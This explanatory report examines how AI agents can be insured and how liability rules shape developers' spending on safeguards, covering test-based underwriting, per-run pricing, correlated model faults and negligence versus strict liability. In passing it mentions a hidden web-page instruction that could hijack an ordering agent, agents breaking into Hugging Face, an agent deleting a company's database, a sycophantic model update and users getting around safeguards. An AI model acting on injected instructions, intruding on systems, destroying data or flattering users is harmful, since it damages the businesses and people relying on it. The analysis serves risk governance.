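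Incident databases define "deployer" differently, so *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, identifies the deployer from the underlying articles. Its rules exclude people who use AI privately but include a provider that leaks what its users typed. An insurer that combined two databases without checking their definitions could assign a loss to the wrong kind of customer.

Lawsuits are easier to count, and generative AI suits in the United States rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a Gallagher Re report described in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). But in *Visible to the Court* (2026), an analysis of federal court opinions, 58.7% of the claims brought by companies concern intellectual property. Court opinions also exclude disputes that settle early or go to arbitration.

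Median settlement figures can also mislead, because an insurer needs the average. The insurance firm Testudo put the median for settled AI lawsuits at $4 million, according to Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025). In the same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, the largest copyright settlement in history, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). If 99 cases settled for $4 million each and one for $1.5 billion, the median would still be $4 million but the average would be about $19 million. The copyright case was about training data rather than an agent's actions, so insurers covering agents need a separate average for losses that agents cause.

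### Tests in place of a claims history

Cristian Trout and colleagues propose pricing insurance for agents largely from tests of the agents. Trout, their report's lead author, works for AIUC, which sells agent insurance and would benefit if insurers adopted this method. The co-authors include employees of other insurers, AI developers and universities, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim.

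The method replaces the missing history with three kinds of evidence. Performance evaluations run the agent on tasks like those it will do for the customer and give a rough probability of failure. In red teaming, experts try to make the agent misbehave, which helps show how large a loss could be. For teams of agents, testers can corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others contain the error or spread it. Because models and attacks change, the customer has to repeat the tests during the policy.

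Insurers then use audits to screen applicants. An underwriter, who decides whether to insure a customer and on what terms, would ask how much the agent can do without approval and who is responsible for managing its risks. One suggested question is whether that person knows the "rule of two", which says an agent should have no more than two of three powers: reading untrusted content, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The rule mainly prevents data theft. The chain's ordering agent would satisfy it if it could not see any private data, but a hidden instruction on a haulier's web page could still make the agent raise the temperature.

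Insurers can measure exposure with usage data. A customer's revenue or number of staff is a poor measure of how much work its agents do, and AIUC's partners have seen use jump when a company moves from a pilot to full production. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could report a customer's usage to the insurer, much as a device in a car reports mileage.

Nuclear insurance is a precedent for pricing a new technology with few claims. Early nuclear insurers relied on engineers and site inspections, and estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. A later study found that this was the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. However, reactors change slowly enough for an inspection to remain useful for years.

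A more basic limit is that tests of agents can't easily establish very low failure rates. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Supporting the rate of one in 10 million used in the premium example would take about 30 million runs without a serious failure. Tests are better for comparing applicants. If one agent fails five times as often as another, an insurer has good reason to charge more to cover it, even though the insurer can't tell from either result how often a multimillion-dollar loss will occur.

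### AIUC-1 and Underwriters Laboratories

An insurer can save work by accepting a certificate in place of its own audit. AIUC-1 is a standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents that businesses use. AIUC first released it in 2025 and revises it every quarter. To be certified, an agent must reach set scores in tests that third parties repeat each quarter. The standard also requires specific safeguards. For example, it requires measures against invented answers, such as citations the user can check and filters that compare the agent's statements with its sources. By contrast, the international standard ISO 42001 covers how an organization manages AI, sets no test scores and does not mention invented answers.

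This detail makes AIUC-1 more useful to an underwriter but more burdensome for the customer, who has to keep up with its revisions. AIUC-1 does not include controls for cloud hosts or model developers, so a certificate for Cursor would not have covered the permissions on Railway's tokens. An insurer may also refuse a claim if the customer's certification has lapsed. Without a claims history, insurers can only assume that certified agents cause fewer losses.

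Trout and colleagues compare the standard to the work of Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Property insurers founded UL in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. It wrote standards and tested products, and its mark became an informal condition for insurance. Building and electrical codes later required certification for some products. In 1995, for instance, UL investigated a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. UL published a standard the next year, and the national electrical code required the device from 1999. American home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements in buildings and wiring probably contributed.

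That process took four years from investigation to code, which is a long time for an AI product. An agent builder can also replace the model behind a certified agent overnight, whereas a certified fuse stays the same after it leaves the factory. AIUC's quarterly revisions address the slow pace but only partly address model changes, since an agent could change the day after its test. UL's founders were property insurers who shared an interest in fewer fires. AIUC is a single company that sells both insurance and the standard by which insurers would judge applicants, so it has a commercial reason to make certification popular as well as strict.

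### Pricing a single run

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing insurance for each run of an agent instead of for the product, a method they call trace-economic underwriting. Its unit of risk combines one customer, one task and the trace of what the agent did, because the same command can be harmless in a test system and ruinous in a bank. They limit the method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed kind of task, limited permissions and comparable past runs. Insurers would have no comparable runs to use in pricing an agent that can do anything.

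Software first scores each action in the trace, mainly by how hard it is to undo. Reading a file scores zero and a permanent deletion scores one. The method turns these scores into a probability of a claim and calculates the expected payment:

Expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × the average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Here p is the probability of a claim, v measures how clearly the records attribute the loss to the agent, ρ is the share of the loss the customer keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the policy limit. Suppose a run has a 1% chance of causing the chain's $2.2 million loss, under a policy with a $250,000 deductible and a $1 million limit. If v is 0.9 and the chain keeps 10%, the expected claim is $8,100. If poor logs reduce v to 0.5, the expected claim falls to $4,500. The customer with worse records is cheaper to insure only because the insurer expects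 to pay fewer of its claims.

The premium adds a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In one worked example, an agent repairs some code and then changes a live database without a trial run. The method estimates a 22% chance of failure and $29,200 at stake, which gives an expected loss of $6,453 and a premium of $12,324. Few customers would pay that for one job. It would make more sense to have an engineer check the command first, which Xu and colleagues assume costs $80. The review would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by 1.3%.

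Xu and colleagues compared ways of pricing insurance on 25,000 simulated agent runs. With one flat price for the product, the average error was $17,700 per run, and low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000. Basing the price on the customer, the task and the run's trace cut the average error to $569. On 1,000 real traces of coding agents, sending the riskiest 18.8% of runs for review reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. Stopping every action on a list of dangerous types affected 25.7% of runs and left that average at about $5,000.

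### How much of the gain was built in

Xu and colleagues prove that using more information about a risk cannot make the best possible price less accurate, and makes it more accurate whenever customers of the same product have different expected losses. The customers in their simulation differ enormously, so a flat price was bound to do badly there.

The size of the gain depends on the simulation's design. For each run, the software draws a hidden probability of failure and uses it both to generate the trace, with some random noise, and to calculate the "correct" expected loss. The trace therefore contains the answer, only slightly obscured by the noise. In the simulation, the ranking of runs by estimated risk has a correlation of 0.948 with their true ranking.

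Real traces are much less informative. On 5,000 runs by real coding agents, the risk score predicted failure with an AUC of 0.637, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The AUC is not directly comparable with the dollar figures, but it suggests that most of the improvement from $17,700 to $569 would not carry over to real claims. Some of it probably would, because insurers can observe what data a customer's agent can reach and what that data is worth.

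The 72% reduction has a similar weakness. The agents' actions were real, but the researchers estimated the losses using their own rules, then used the same estimates to choose which runs to review. The result shows that reviewers can concentrate on a small share of runs if the estimates are right.

An expert check offers only limited support for the estimates. A second expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but the labels were already filled in, which makes agreement more likely. In the reviewed sheet, the reasoning about loss is marked fully convincing for 53.7% of the runs and partly convincing for the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the check does not validate the dollar amounts, and they present their results as a way to compare pricing policies, not as rates an insurer could charge.

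### A fault that every policyholder shares

Insurance works because accidents to different customers mostly happen independently. Suppose each policyholder has a 2% chance each year of losing $1 million. The expected claim is $20,000 per policy per year, and the average claim becomes more predictable as the insurer signs up more customers.

Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a shared model develops a fault, causing 30% of policyholders to lose a further $1 million each. The expected claim rises only to $23,000. The table shows how much the average claim per policy varies from year to year, measured by its standard deviation.

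| Policyholders | Independent losses only | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $14,000 | $33,300 |
| 10,000 | $1,400 | $29,900 |
| 1,000,000 | $140 | $29,800 |

The second column shrinks towards zero, but the third hardly changes after the first 10,000 customers, because a larger insurer has more customers with the same faulty model. At a premium of $30,000, an insurer with 10,000 customers collects $300 million a year, but it owes about $3.2 billion in the year of the fault. To survive that year without help, it would need another $290,000 in capital for every policy. If investors wanted an extra 8% a year for putting that capital at risk, the accumulation loading would have to cover $23,200 per policy, which is more than the expected claims.

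The 1% and 30% are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real figures. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the business market for foundation models. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering to users everywhere, and the company withdrew the update a week later. Many agent builders keep a second provider's model ready, but a backup helps more during an outage than after a model has sent the wrong payment. A single appeal court ruling that expanded liability could also raise the cost of many claims at once.

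*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) is more optimistic about common problems such as invented answers and leaked information, which it treats as often independent across deployments. That is reasonable while the underlying model stays the same, but an update that makes the model invent answers more often raises the risk for every deployer using it at once.

Insurers currently protect themselves by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures of the upstream model. To apply that exclusion to the PocketOS loss, an insurer would need a provenance record that traced the fault to Anthropic's model. Without one, it might have to pay for the kind of loss it meant to exclude. Proposals for covering the largest catastrophes include industry mutuals and government backstops.

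A higher loading also drives customers away. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, premiums with a small tail charge covered claims and administrative costs without outside capital in only 23.8% of trials. More than tripling the charge raised that to 79.8%, but insurance was then worth buying for only about half of the simulated runs. Reviewing risky actions beforehand raised the share of runs worth insuring to 67.5%.

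### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Adverse selection occurs when the customers most eager to buy insurance are those most likely to claim. Suppose half of all deployers supervise their agents carefully and have expected losses of $10,000 a year, while the others are careless and have expected losses of $50,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge $30,000 just to cover claims. The careful companies find this too expensive and leave, and the insurer must then charge $50,000. In Xu and colleagues' simulated market, a flat price likewise drives out lower-risk customers until mostly high-risk financial customers remain.

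A survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, provides some evidence of the same pattern. Companies that use generative AI extensively, or have already had a serious AI incident, tend to be more interested in insurance. Heavy use is not a problem for the insurer if the premium rises with it. A past incident is harder to interpret, since the company may be careless or may have fixed the fault and become safer than its competitors. The insurer needs the incident report and new test results to tell which is true.

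Moral hazard arises after the sale, when an insured customer has less reason to be careful. Suppose a confirmation step would cost the supermarket chain $20,000 a year and reduce the annual chance of a $2.2 million loss from 2% to 1%. Without insurance, the step saves an expected $22,000 a year and is worth buying. With insurance and a $250,000 deductible, it saves the chain only $2,500, and the other $19,500 goes to the insurer. The chain will buy the step only if the insurer passes on most of that $19,500 through a lower premium, and the insurer needs evidence that the step exists and works before doing so. A larger deductible would also give the chain more reason to buy the step, but would leave it with more of the loss it wanted to insure.

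Insurance discounts for good practice have worked in medicine. American anaesthetists who adopted safety practices from the Closed Claims Project paid 15% to 25% less for malpractice insurance. Deaths under anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and training probably account for part of the decline, but the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage also fell.

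Competition can undo such arrangements, because an insurer that requires tests and confirmation steps may lose business to a rival that requires neither. Trout and colleagues think cyber insurers could have spread basic protections, such as a second login step, much earlier if the whole market had required them, and that this would have lessened the surge in ransomware that sharply raised premiums in 2020 and 2021. CSIS says the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify what its customers did.

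## How liability changes what developers spend on safeguards

A discount for installing a confirmation step matters only to a company that expects to pay for accidents, directly or through its premiums. Economists' standard model of how that expectation affects spending on safety comes largely from the work of Steven Shavell, who teaches law and economics at Harvard. The model applies to a company that makes AI agents much as it does to one that runs a chemical plant.

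### The model of care

In this model, a company chooses how much to spend on precautions, which economists call care. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The best level for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm, and at that level one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the ideal conditions under which liability leads companies to choose that level: the companies are rational, fully informed and uninsured, and the courts work as the law intends.

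Suppose an agent could cause one accident costing $100 million. If its developer (here either the model developer or the agent builder) spends x million dollars on safeguards, the chance of the accident is:

0.1 × e^(−x/2)

The chance is 10% with no safeguards, about 6.1% after the first million dollars and about 3.7% after the second. A developer that will have to pay for any accident minimizes its total expected cost, in millions:

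x + 100 × 0.1 × e^(−x/2)

The minimum is at x = 2 ln 5, or $3.22 million. The table compares this with cases where the developer expects to pay for less than the full harm.

| | Expected payment after an accident | Spending on safeguards | Chance of harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $100 million | $3.22 million | 2% | $5.22 million |
| Claimants can prove their case half the time | $50 million | $1.83 million | 4% | $5.83 million |
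| Developer can pay only $40 million | $40 million | $1.39 million | 5% | $6.39 million |
| Developer can pay only $20 million | $20 million | Nothing | 10% | $10 million |

The legal rule is the same in every row. Missing records can move a developer from the first row to the second, and a shortage of assets moves it to the third or fourth. When both problems occur, their effects multiply. A developer that can pay $40 million, and loses only half the cases it should lose, expects to pay $20 million after an accident. It therefore spends nothing on safeguards, although neither problem alone would have that effect.

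If better records let every claimant prove their case, the combined cost in the last column would fall by about $610,000, so a log that cost less than that would be worth keeping. But the developer's own expected costs would rise by $1.39 million, which is one reason companies may prefer to keep poor records.

The figures are invented, and no developer knows its own curve this precisely. The model also leaves out safety research that helps everyone. As a post from the Institute for Law & AI points out, liability alone does not lead developers to fund enough of this research, because it is a public good. A $3 million project that would save three developers $2 million each in expected damages is worth doing, but none of them would pay for it alone.

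Customers can also punish the developer of an unsafe product by leaving, so Trout expects liability to matter less when the victims are customers than when they are outsiders. PocketOS can stop using Cursor, for example, but the driver at the rental counter had no say in whether PocketOS used it.

### Developers that cannot pay

The fourth row describes a judgment-proof developer, one that cannot pay all the damages it owes. Small companies can easily be judgment-proof, but so can a large one if the harm is large enough. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes an accident so costly that damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance. Beyond that point, a worse accident would cost the company nothing more.

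Trout describes a complication found by the economist Randolph Beard. A developer that might go bankrupt pays for safeguards partly with money that claimants would otherwise collect, so safeguards cost it less. In the example, this effect raises spending from $1.39 million to only $1.42 million for the developer with $40 million, and from nothing to about $175,000 for the one with $20 million. Shavell responds that the effect matters less when an accident is unlikely.

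Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. If the developer with $20 million must buy $100 million of cover, an insurer that can see its safeguards will charge about $10 million if the developer has none and $2 million if it has spent $3.22 million on them. The developer then has the same reason to spend that amount as a company that could pay the whole loss itself.

In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage they could not afford to pay for. Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) uses state records to compare the effects on small and large firms. Violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). That difference makes it unlikely that a general improvement in the industry caused the drop among small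 drillers.

Some of the improvement came from companies leaving. Small drillers cut production, those with the worst environmental records left the market, and larger firms with better records took over most of the output. A similar rule for AI might make developers more careful but also reduce the number of small ones. Texas insurers could look at a driller's safety history, but an AI agent may have only a few months of history to examine.

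Companies can respond to liability by moving the risk to someone who cannot pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas wells with low revenue are especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue. The new owners produce similar amounts but are less likely to plug the wells, which leaves an environmental risk. An AI company could likewise put its riskiest agent in a subsidiary with few assets.

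A deposit required before release is harder to avoid than damages claimed after a loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence. A catastrophe would hurt both, whichever of them caused it, so the shared harm does not affect whether either chooses to go first. If only the company releasing the system can lose its deposit, a larger deposit makes that company wait for a larger reward before taking the risk.

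### Negligence and strict liability

The figures so far are based on strict liability, under which a developer is liable even if it took care. Under negligence, if courts define reasonable care as spending $3.22 million on safeguards, the developer compares the cost of meeting that standard with the cost of spending less and sometimes paying damages.

| Problem | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
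| None | $3.22 million; 2% chance of harm | $3.22 million; 2% |
| Claimants prove half of valid cases | $1.83 million; 4% | $3.22 million; 2% |
| Developer can pay only $40 million | $1.39 million; 5% | $3.22 million; 2% |
| Both problems | Nothing; 10% | Nothing; 10% |

Negligence does better in the middle rows because meeting the standard removes all liability at once. The developer with $40 million can comply for $3.22 million. Its best alternative is to spend $1.39 million on safeguards and face $2 million in expected damages, a total of $3.39 million. The advantage disappears abruptly when the expected payment falls below about $37 million, because falling short of the standard then costs less than meeting it.

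These results assume that courts know what reasonable care is and that claimants can prove carelessness as easily as they can prove that the agent caused the harm. With AI agents, carelessness is often harder to prove. Suppose half of claimants can prove causation, and 60% of those can also prove that the developer was careless. A careless developer would then pay in 30% of cases under negligence and 50% under strict liability. It would spend $0.81 million on safeguards under negligence, leaving a 6.7% chance of harm, and $1.83 million under strict liability, leaving a 4% chance.

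Whether negligence or strict liability works better therefore depends partly on the precaution. Negligence should work well for a delay on deletions, and less well for a model developer's internal training and testing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the related argument that AI's complexity can obscure the facts a claimant needs to prove negligence, and presents strict liability as a viable alternative.

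Negligence and strict liability also differ in how they affect a company's activity level, the economists' term for how much it does. For a driver, care is how cautiously they drive each mile, and activity is the number of miles. A developer that meets the negligence standard spends $3.22 million on safeguards, and its victims bear the remaining $2 million of expected harm. If customers value the agent at $4 million and pay that much, the developer makes $0.78 million by releasing it, even though the agent costs society $5.22 million. Under strict liability the developer would also pay for the harm, so it would lose money on the agent and not release it.

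Courts in negligence cases rarely consider whether a company ran too many agents, because they can more easily judge whether a safeguard was missing. This omission matters for AI agents because a deployer can go from ten runs a day to 10,000 without hiring anyone.

But strict liability can keep useful products off the market. If the same agent were worth $6 million to its users, society would gain $0.78 million from its release. If the developer could charge users only $4 million, however, it would withdraw the agent, because it would pay for all the harm and collect only part of the benefit.

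The law professor Mark Geistfeld raises another objection to strict liability in an abstract posted on LexBlog. Many injured people already have health or other insurance, so strict liability would make companies insure many of the same injuries again. Companies would pass the cost on in prices, and the public could be worse off even if accidents became rarer. The objection is stronger for bodily injury than for a deleted database, which the victim's own policy may not cover.

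### When the deployer can prevent the harm too

In most agent accidents, at least two companies could have reduced the risk. Suppose the developer can add a check on dangerous commands for $2 million, and the deployer can restrict the agent's access for $1 million. Each precaution cuts the chance of a $100 million accident by 60%.

| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Chance of harm | Precautions plus expected harm |
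|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | 10% | $10 million |
| Developer only | $2 million | 4% | $6 million |
| Deployer only | $1 million | 4% | $5 million |
| Both | $3 million | 1.6% | $4.6 million |

The best result requires precautions from both the developer and the deployer, but if one company bears all the liability, the other has no reason to act. If they split the damages equally, the developer still has too little reason to add its check. Once the deployer has acted, the check would prevent another $2.4 million of expected harm, but the developer would save only half of that, $1.2 million, which is less than the check costs.

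A negligence rule works here if the company that omits its precaution pays for the accident. Another solution is to make the developer pay unless the deployer was careless. The deployer then restricts access to avoid liability, and the developer adds the check because it must pay for all the remaining harm. This second rule is easier to apply because a court has to examine only the deployer's conduct, not how the developer built or tested the agent.

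Neither solution works if the deployer is too poor to cover the loss. A deployer with $10 million expects to lose only $0.4 million by leaving access open, so it will not spend $1 million to restrict it. Making the developer fully liable would then be better, even though its precaution costs twice as much. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes allocating liability according to both a company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it afterwards. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, point out that people who misuse AI may also be judgment-proof, which raises the question of whether developers should be liable for what those users do.

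Developers and deployers also know different things about an agent's risks. A developer sees how its agent fails across thousands of customers, while a deployer knows which of its own databases it cannot do without. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to this chain and warns that any party with no exposure to liability will underinvest. In its example, the person who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, but the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

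#### What contracts do to the incentive

Companies can also pass the cost of liability to one another through prices. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a market in which one developer supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The developer trains the model for safety and negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents, but the developer still gains from making the model safer because it can charge the firms more.

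The developer may still spend too little on training. Better training helps every firm, but each firm negotiates alone and the developer receives only part of the gain. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more training, but nobody negotiates for them as a group. Competition, however, generally leads the firms themselves to spend more than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because a safer agent lowers a firm's costs and helps it take business from its rivals.

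Extra safety work by the developer can also replace work by the firms. If each firm wants 100 units of safety and the developer raises its contribution from 30 to 60, the firm cuts its own from 70 to 40, and the finished agent is no safer. The agent becomes safer only if the developer supplies more than 100 units.

In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the firms to the developer changes only the developer's fees, which rise to cover its new costs. Adding new liability can raise or lower spending on safety. If it adds 20% to the accident costs that training can reduce and cuts the product's margin by 10%, the incentive to invest rises by 8%. With the same increase in accident costs but a 20% cut in the margin, the incentive falls by 4%.

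The result about moving liability holds only if the companies can pay damages and negotiate fees and safety spending together. A small deployer that accepts standard terms online can't pay and doesn't negotiate, so a liability cap in those terms may reduce what the vendor spends on safety. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks.

Rules aimed only at the last company in the chain may backfire. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study minimum safety standards. These are regulation, not liability, but the incentive is similar. In an example based on their simplest model, each unit of safety brings in $2 million, which a developer and a specialist firm share equally. Each company's cost, in millions of dollars, is the square of the units it adds. Without regulation, each adds half a unit, for a total of one.

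If the law now requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 0.9 units of safety, the developer can add none, knowing that the specialist will supply all 0.9 and still make a small profit. The standard has then reduced safety by 10%. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can avoid this. Tsoy, who models competition and costs differently, does not find this effect. The prediction therefore depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested on real AI companies.

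### Liability and innovation in medical devices

The evidence from medical devices is better because researchers can compare products and places before and after a change in liability. The effect depends on whether the device's user, its maker or a distant supplier is liable.

In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) found that American laws limiting the liability of doctors and other health care providers reduced medical device patenting on average. A draft of the paper puts the reduction at roughly 14% where states capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. The likely explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that reduce risk. Deployers that fear lawsuits could similarly create demand for safer agents, provided they can tell which agents are safer.

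*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studies 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major group of lawsuits, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. The decline did not spread to other categories, and applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits appeared to be safer than earlier ones, based on reports of deaths and injuries and the number of safety-related patents.

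The study also found that public access to reports of device failures significantly affected the likelihood of a lawsuit. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept some of these reports in a database it did not disclose to the public. Galasso and Luo used this difference in disclosure, along with a 2008 Supreme Court decision that restricted lawsuits over some devices, to check that litigation was behind the drop in new products. The finding about public access supports the care model's prediction that a legal rule has less effect when victims lack evidence.

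The 40% figure may not apply directly to AI agents. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, far longer than most versions of an AI agent stay in use. A developer could replace its product many times before a verdict, and might have less reason to delay a safer version. On the other hand, the device makers already had to satisfy a safety regulator, so liability was not the only pressure on them to improve safety.

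Liability did more damage when it reached suppliers that had little control over the product. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Other suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices, even though the comparison excluded jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits. Patenting by the plastics suppliers did not fall significantly.

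Congress exempted suppliers of materials from this liability in 1998, unless they helped design or make the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer product failures. They see a parallel with AI, where small companies also depend on large suppliers and may go bankrupt after an accident.

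The comparison is incomplete, because implants were a small part of DuPont's business and it did not design them. Agents are a major market for model developers, and how developers train their models directly affects how agents behave. A model developer is therefore less likely than DuPont was to leave the market altogether, and can do more to make the product safe. It might still withdraw from a small, risky use such as medical scheduling if it expected to pay for its customers' mistakes.

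### Anaesthesia and cyber insurance

The anaesthetists' Closed Claims Project is the most encouraging example of insurers' records improving safety, and Trout and colleagues say it also made insurance easier to get. But the tenfold fall in deaths under anaesthesia was measured over time, without a control group of anaesthetists who lacked the project's advice. The claims also come only from patients who sought compensation, so they can show how operations went wrong but not how often.

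Agent insurers could copy the method if they collected traces as detailed as medical files and shared them. The most lasting lessons would probably be about faults in permissions and approval steps, which recur across many products. Advice about one model's errors could be out of date by the time a claim closed.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding the market, hoping that insurers would reward good security with lower premiums. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that insurers mostly did not do so. They asked long lists of questions but rarely tested the answers. A company could truthfully say it used a second login step while leaving some old accounts without one. Most insurers based prices on revenue and industry, which gave customers little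 financial reason to improve their security.

In the care model, if a policy covers the whole $100 million and the premium does not depend on safeguards, the developer spends nothing on them. The insurer then has to charge $10 million just to cover expected claims, almost twice the combined cost of safeguards and insurance under accurate pricing. A $40 million deductible would raise the developer's spending on safeguards to only $1.39 million.

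Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more positive, crediting nervous cyber insurers with helping to make the second login step standard. Both accounts may be right, since an insurer can require one simple control without knowing how secure the rest of a company is. But both rely on the industry's history, and neither measures how many breaches insurance prevented. Simply comparing insured and uninsured companies would not settle this, because companies that buy insurance may already differ in their security.

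Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that AI accidents could be easier to predict than cyberattacks, which come from people who adapt to new defences. They doubt this will help much while the technology changes so fast. An insurer could still ask for a few controls that it can verify, such as read-only access or a delay on deletions, without predicting everything a model might do.

Many insurers have instead excluded AI losses, which CSIS calls regulating by withdrawal. An exclusion removes the moral hazard that insurance creates. In the care model, an uninsured developer with $100 million has an incentive to spend $3.22 million on safeguards, but one with $20 million still spends nothing, and its victims can collect at most $20 million of their $100 million loss.

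## Choosing among proposed liability rules

Liability gives a developer little reason to be careful if victims cannot prove their claims or the developer cannot pay them. Most reform proposals address one of those two problems, and a few address catastrophes too large for any company to pay for.

| Rule | Who pays | What the claimant must prove | Most important record | Likely effect on safeguards |
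|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing negligence law | The careless company | Duty, carelessness, causation and loss | Trace, permissions, earlier alerts | Good for well-known precautions, weak for hidden ones |
| Strict liability for some harms | Usually the model developer | The model caused a harm the rule covers | Provenance record | Stronger, if the developer can pay |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Model developer | A smaller harm that revealed a much larger risk | Trace, test results, earlier near misses | Reaches catastrophic risk if warnings are common |
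| Presumption from a missing log | The company that should have kept it | Everything except the fact the log would have shown | Action log | Rewards logging |
| Safe harbour for certified firms | Often the victim | The firm did not meet the certified standard | Certificate, tests, version in use | Depends on the standard |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, up to a limit | Whatever the liability rule requires | Records the insurer demands | Strong if the price reflects safeguards |
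| Industry mutual and state backstop | All member companies, then taxpayers | Usually causation, without fault | Shared incident and usage data | Companies have reason to watch one another |

A legislature can adopt several of these rules together, and ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research on how to combine different approaches.

### Leaving it to existing law

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He also said the government would not shield AI companies from liability (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, shares Bessent's preference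 for existing law, according to Eastland, and President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

The best argument for this position is that courts can adapt. A regulator has to write rules before anyone knows which safeguards work, while a court can examine the facts of a particular accident. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

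Negligence law examines a narrow set of choices, which is one reason to go further. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines a developer that completes all the standard tests before releasing a model. A user then gets around the safeguards and runs a large internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Another reason is that the main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet nobody would be responsible under existing law. That could happen, but not in every case. OpenAI had received several alerts before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a negligence claim over that intrusion would at least be plausible.

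Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes a view close to the administration's, since he wants to use the agency's existing powers and refuses to treat AI tools as people. Ohm also sees the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices as a possible basis for action. But such action would do little for the businesses that lost bookings in the PocketOS deletion, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that one of the FTC's main powers to sue does not let it recover money for victims.

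The task force's demand that companies disclose incidents immediately also supports the administration's approach, because people cannot sue over incidents they never hear about. The demand's legal basis is less clear. Ohm told the senators that current law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks or exploits their most advanced models, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). But California, New York and Illinois have passed state laws on incident reporting and safety plans for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

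Even supporters of tort law, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence, disagree about how much it can do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think it should mostly fill gaps until a regulator takes over. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem of developers creating risks for other people. His reply is persuasive only if liability is strict enough to make developers pay for those risks.

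### Strict liability for serious harm

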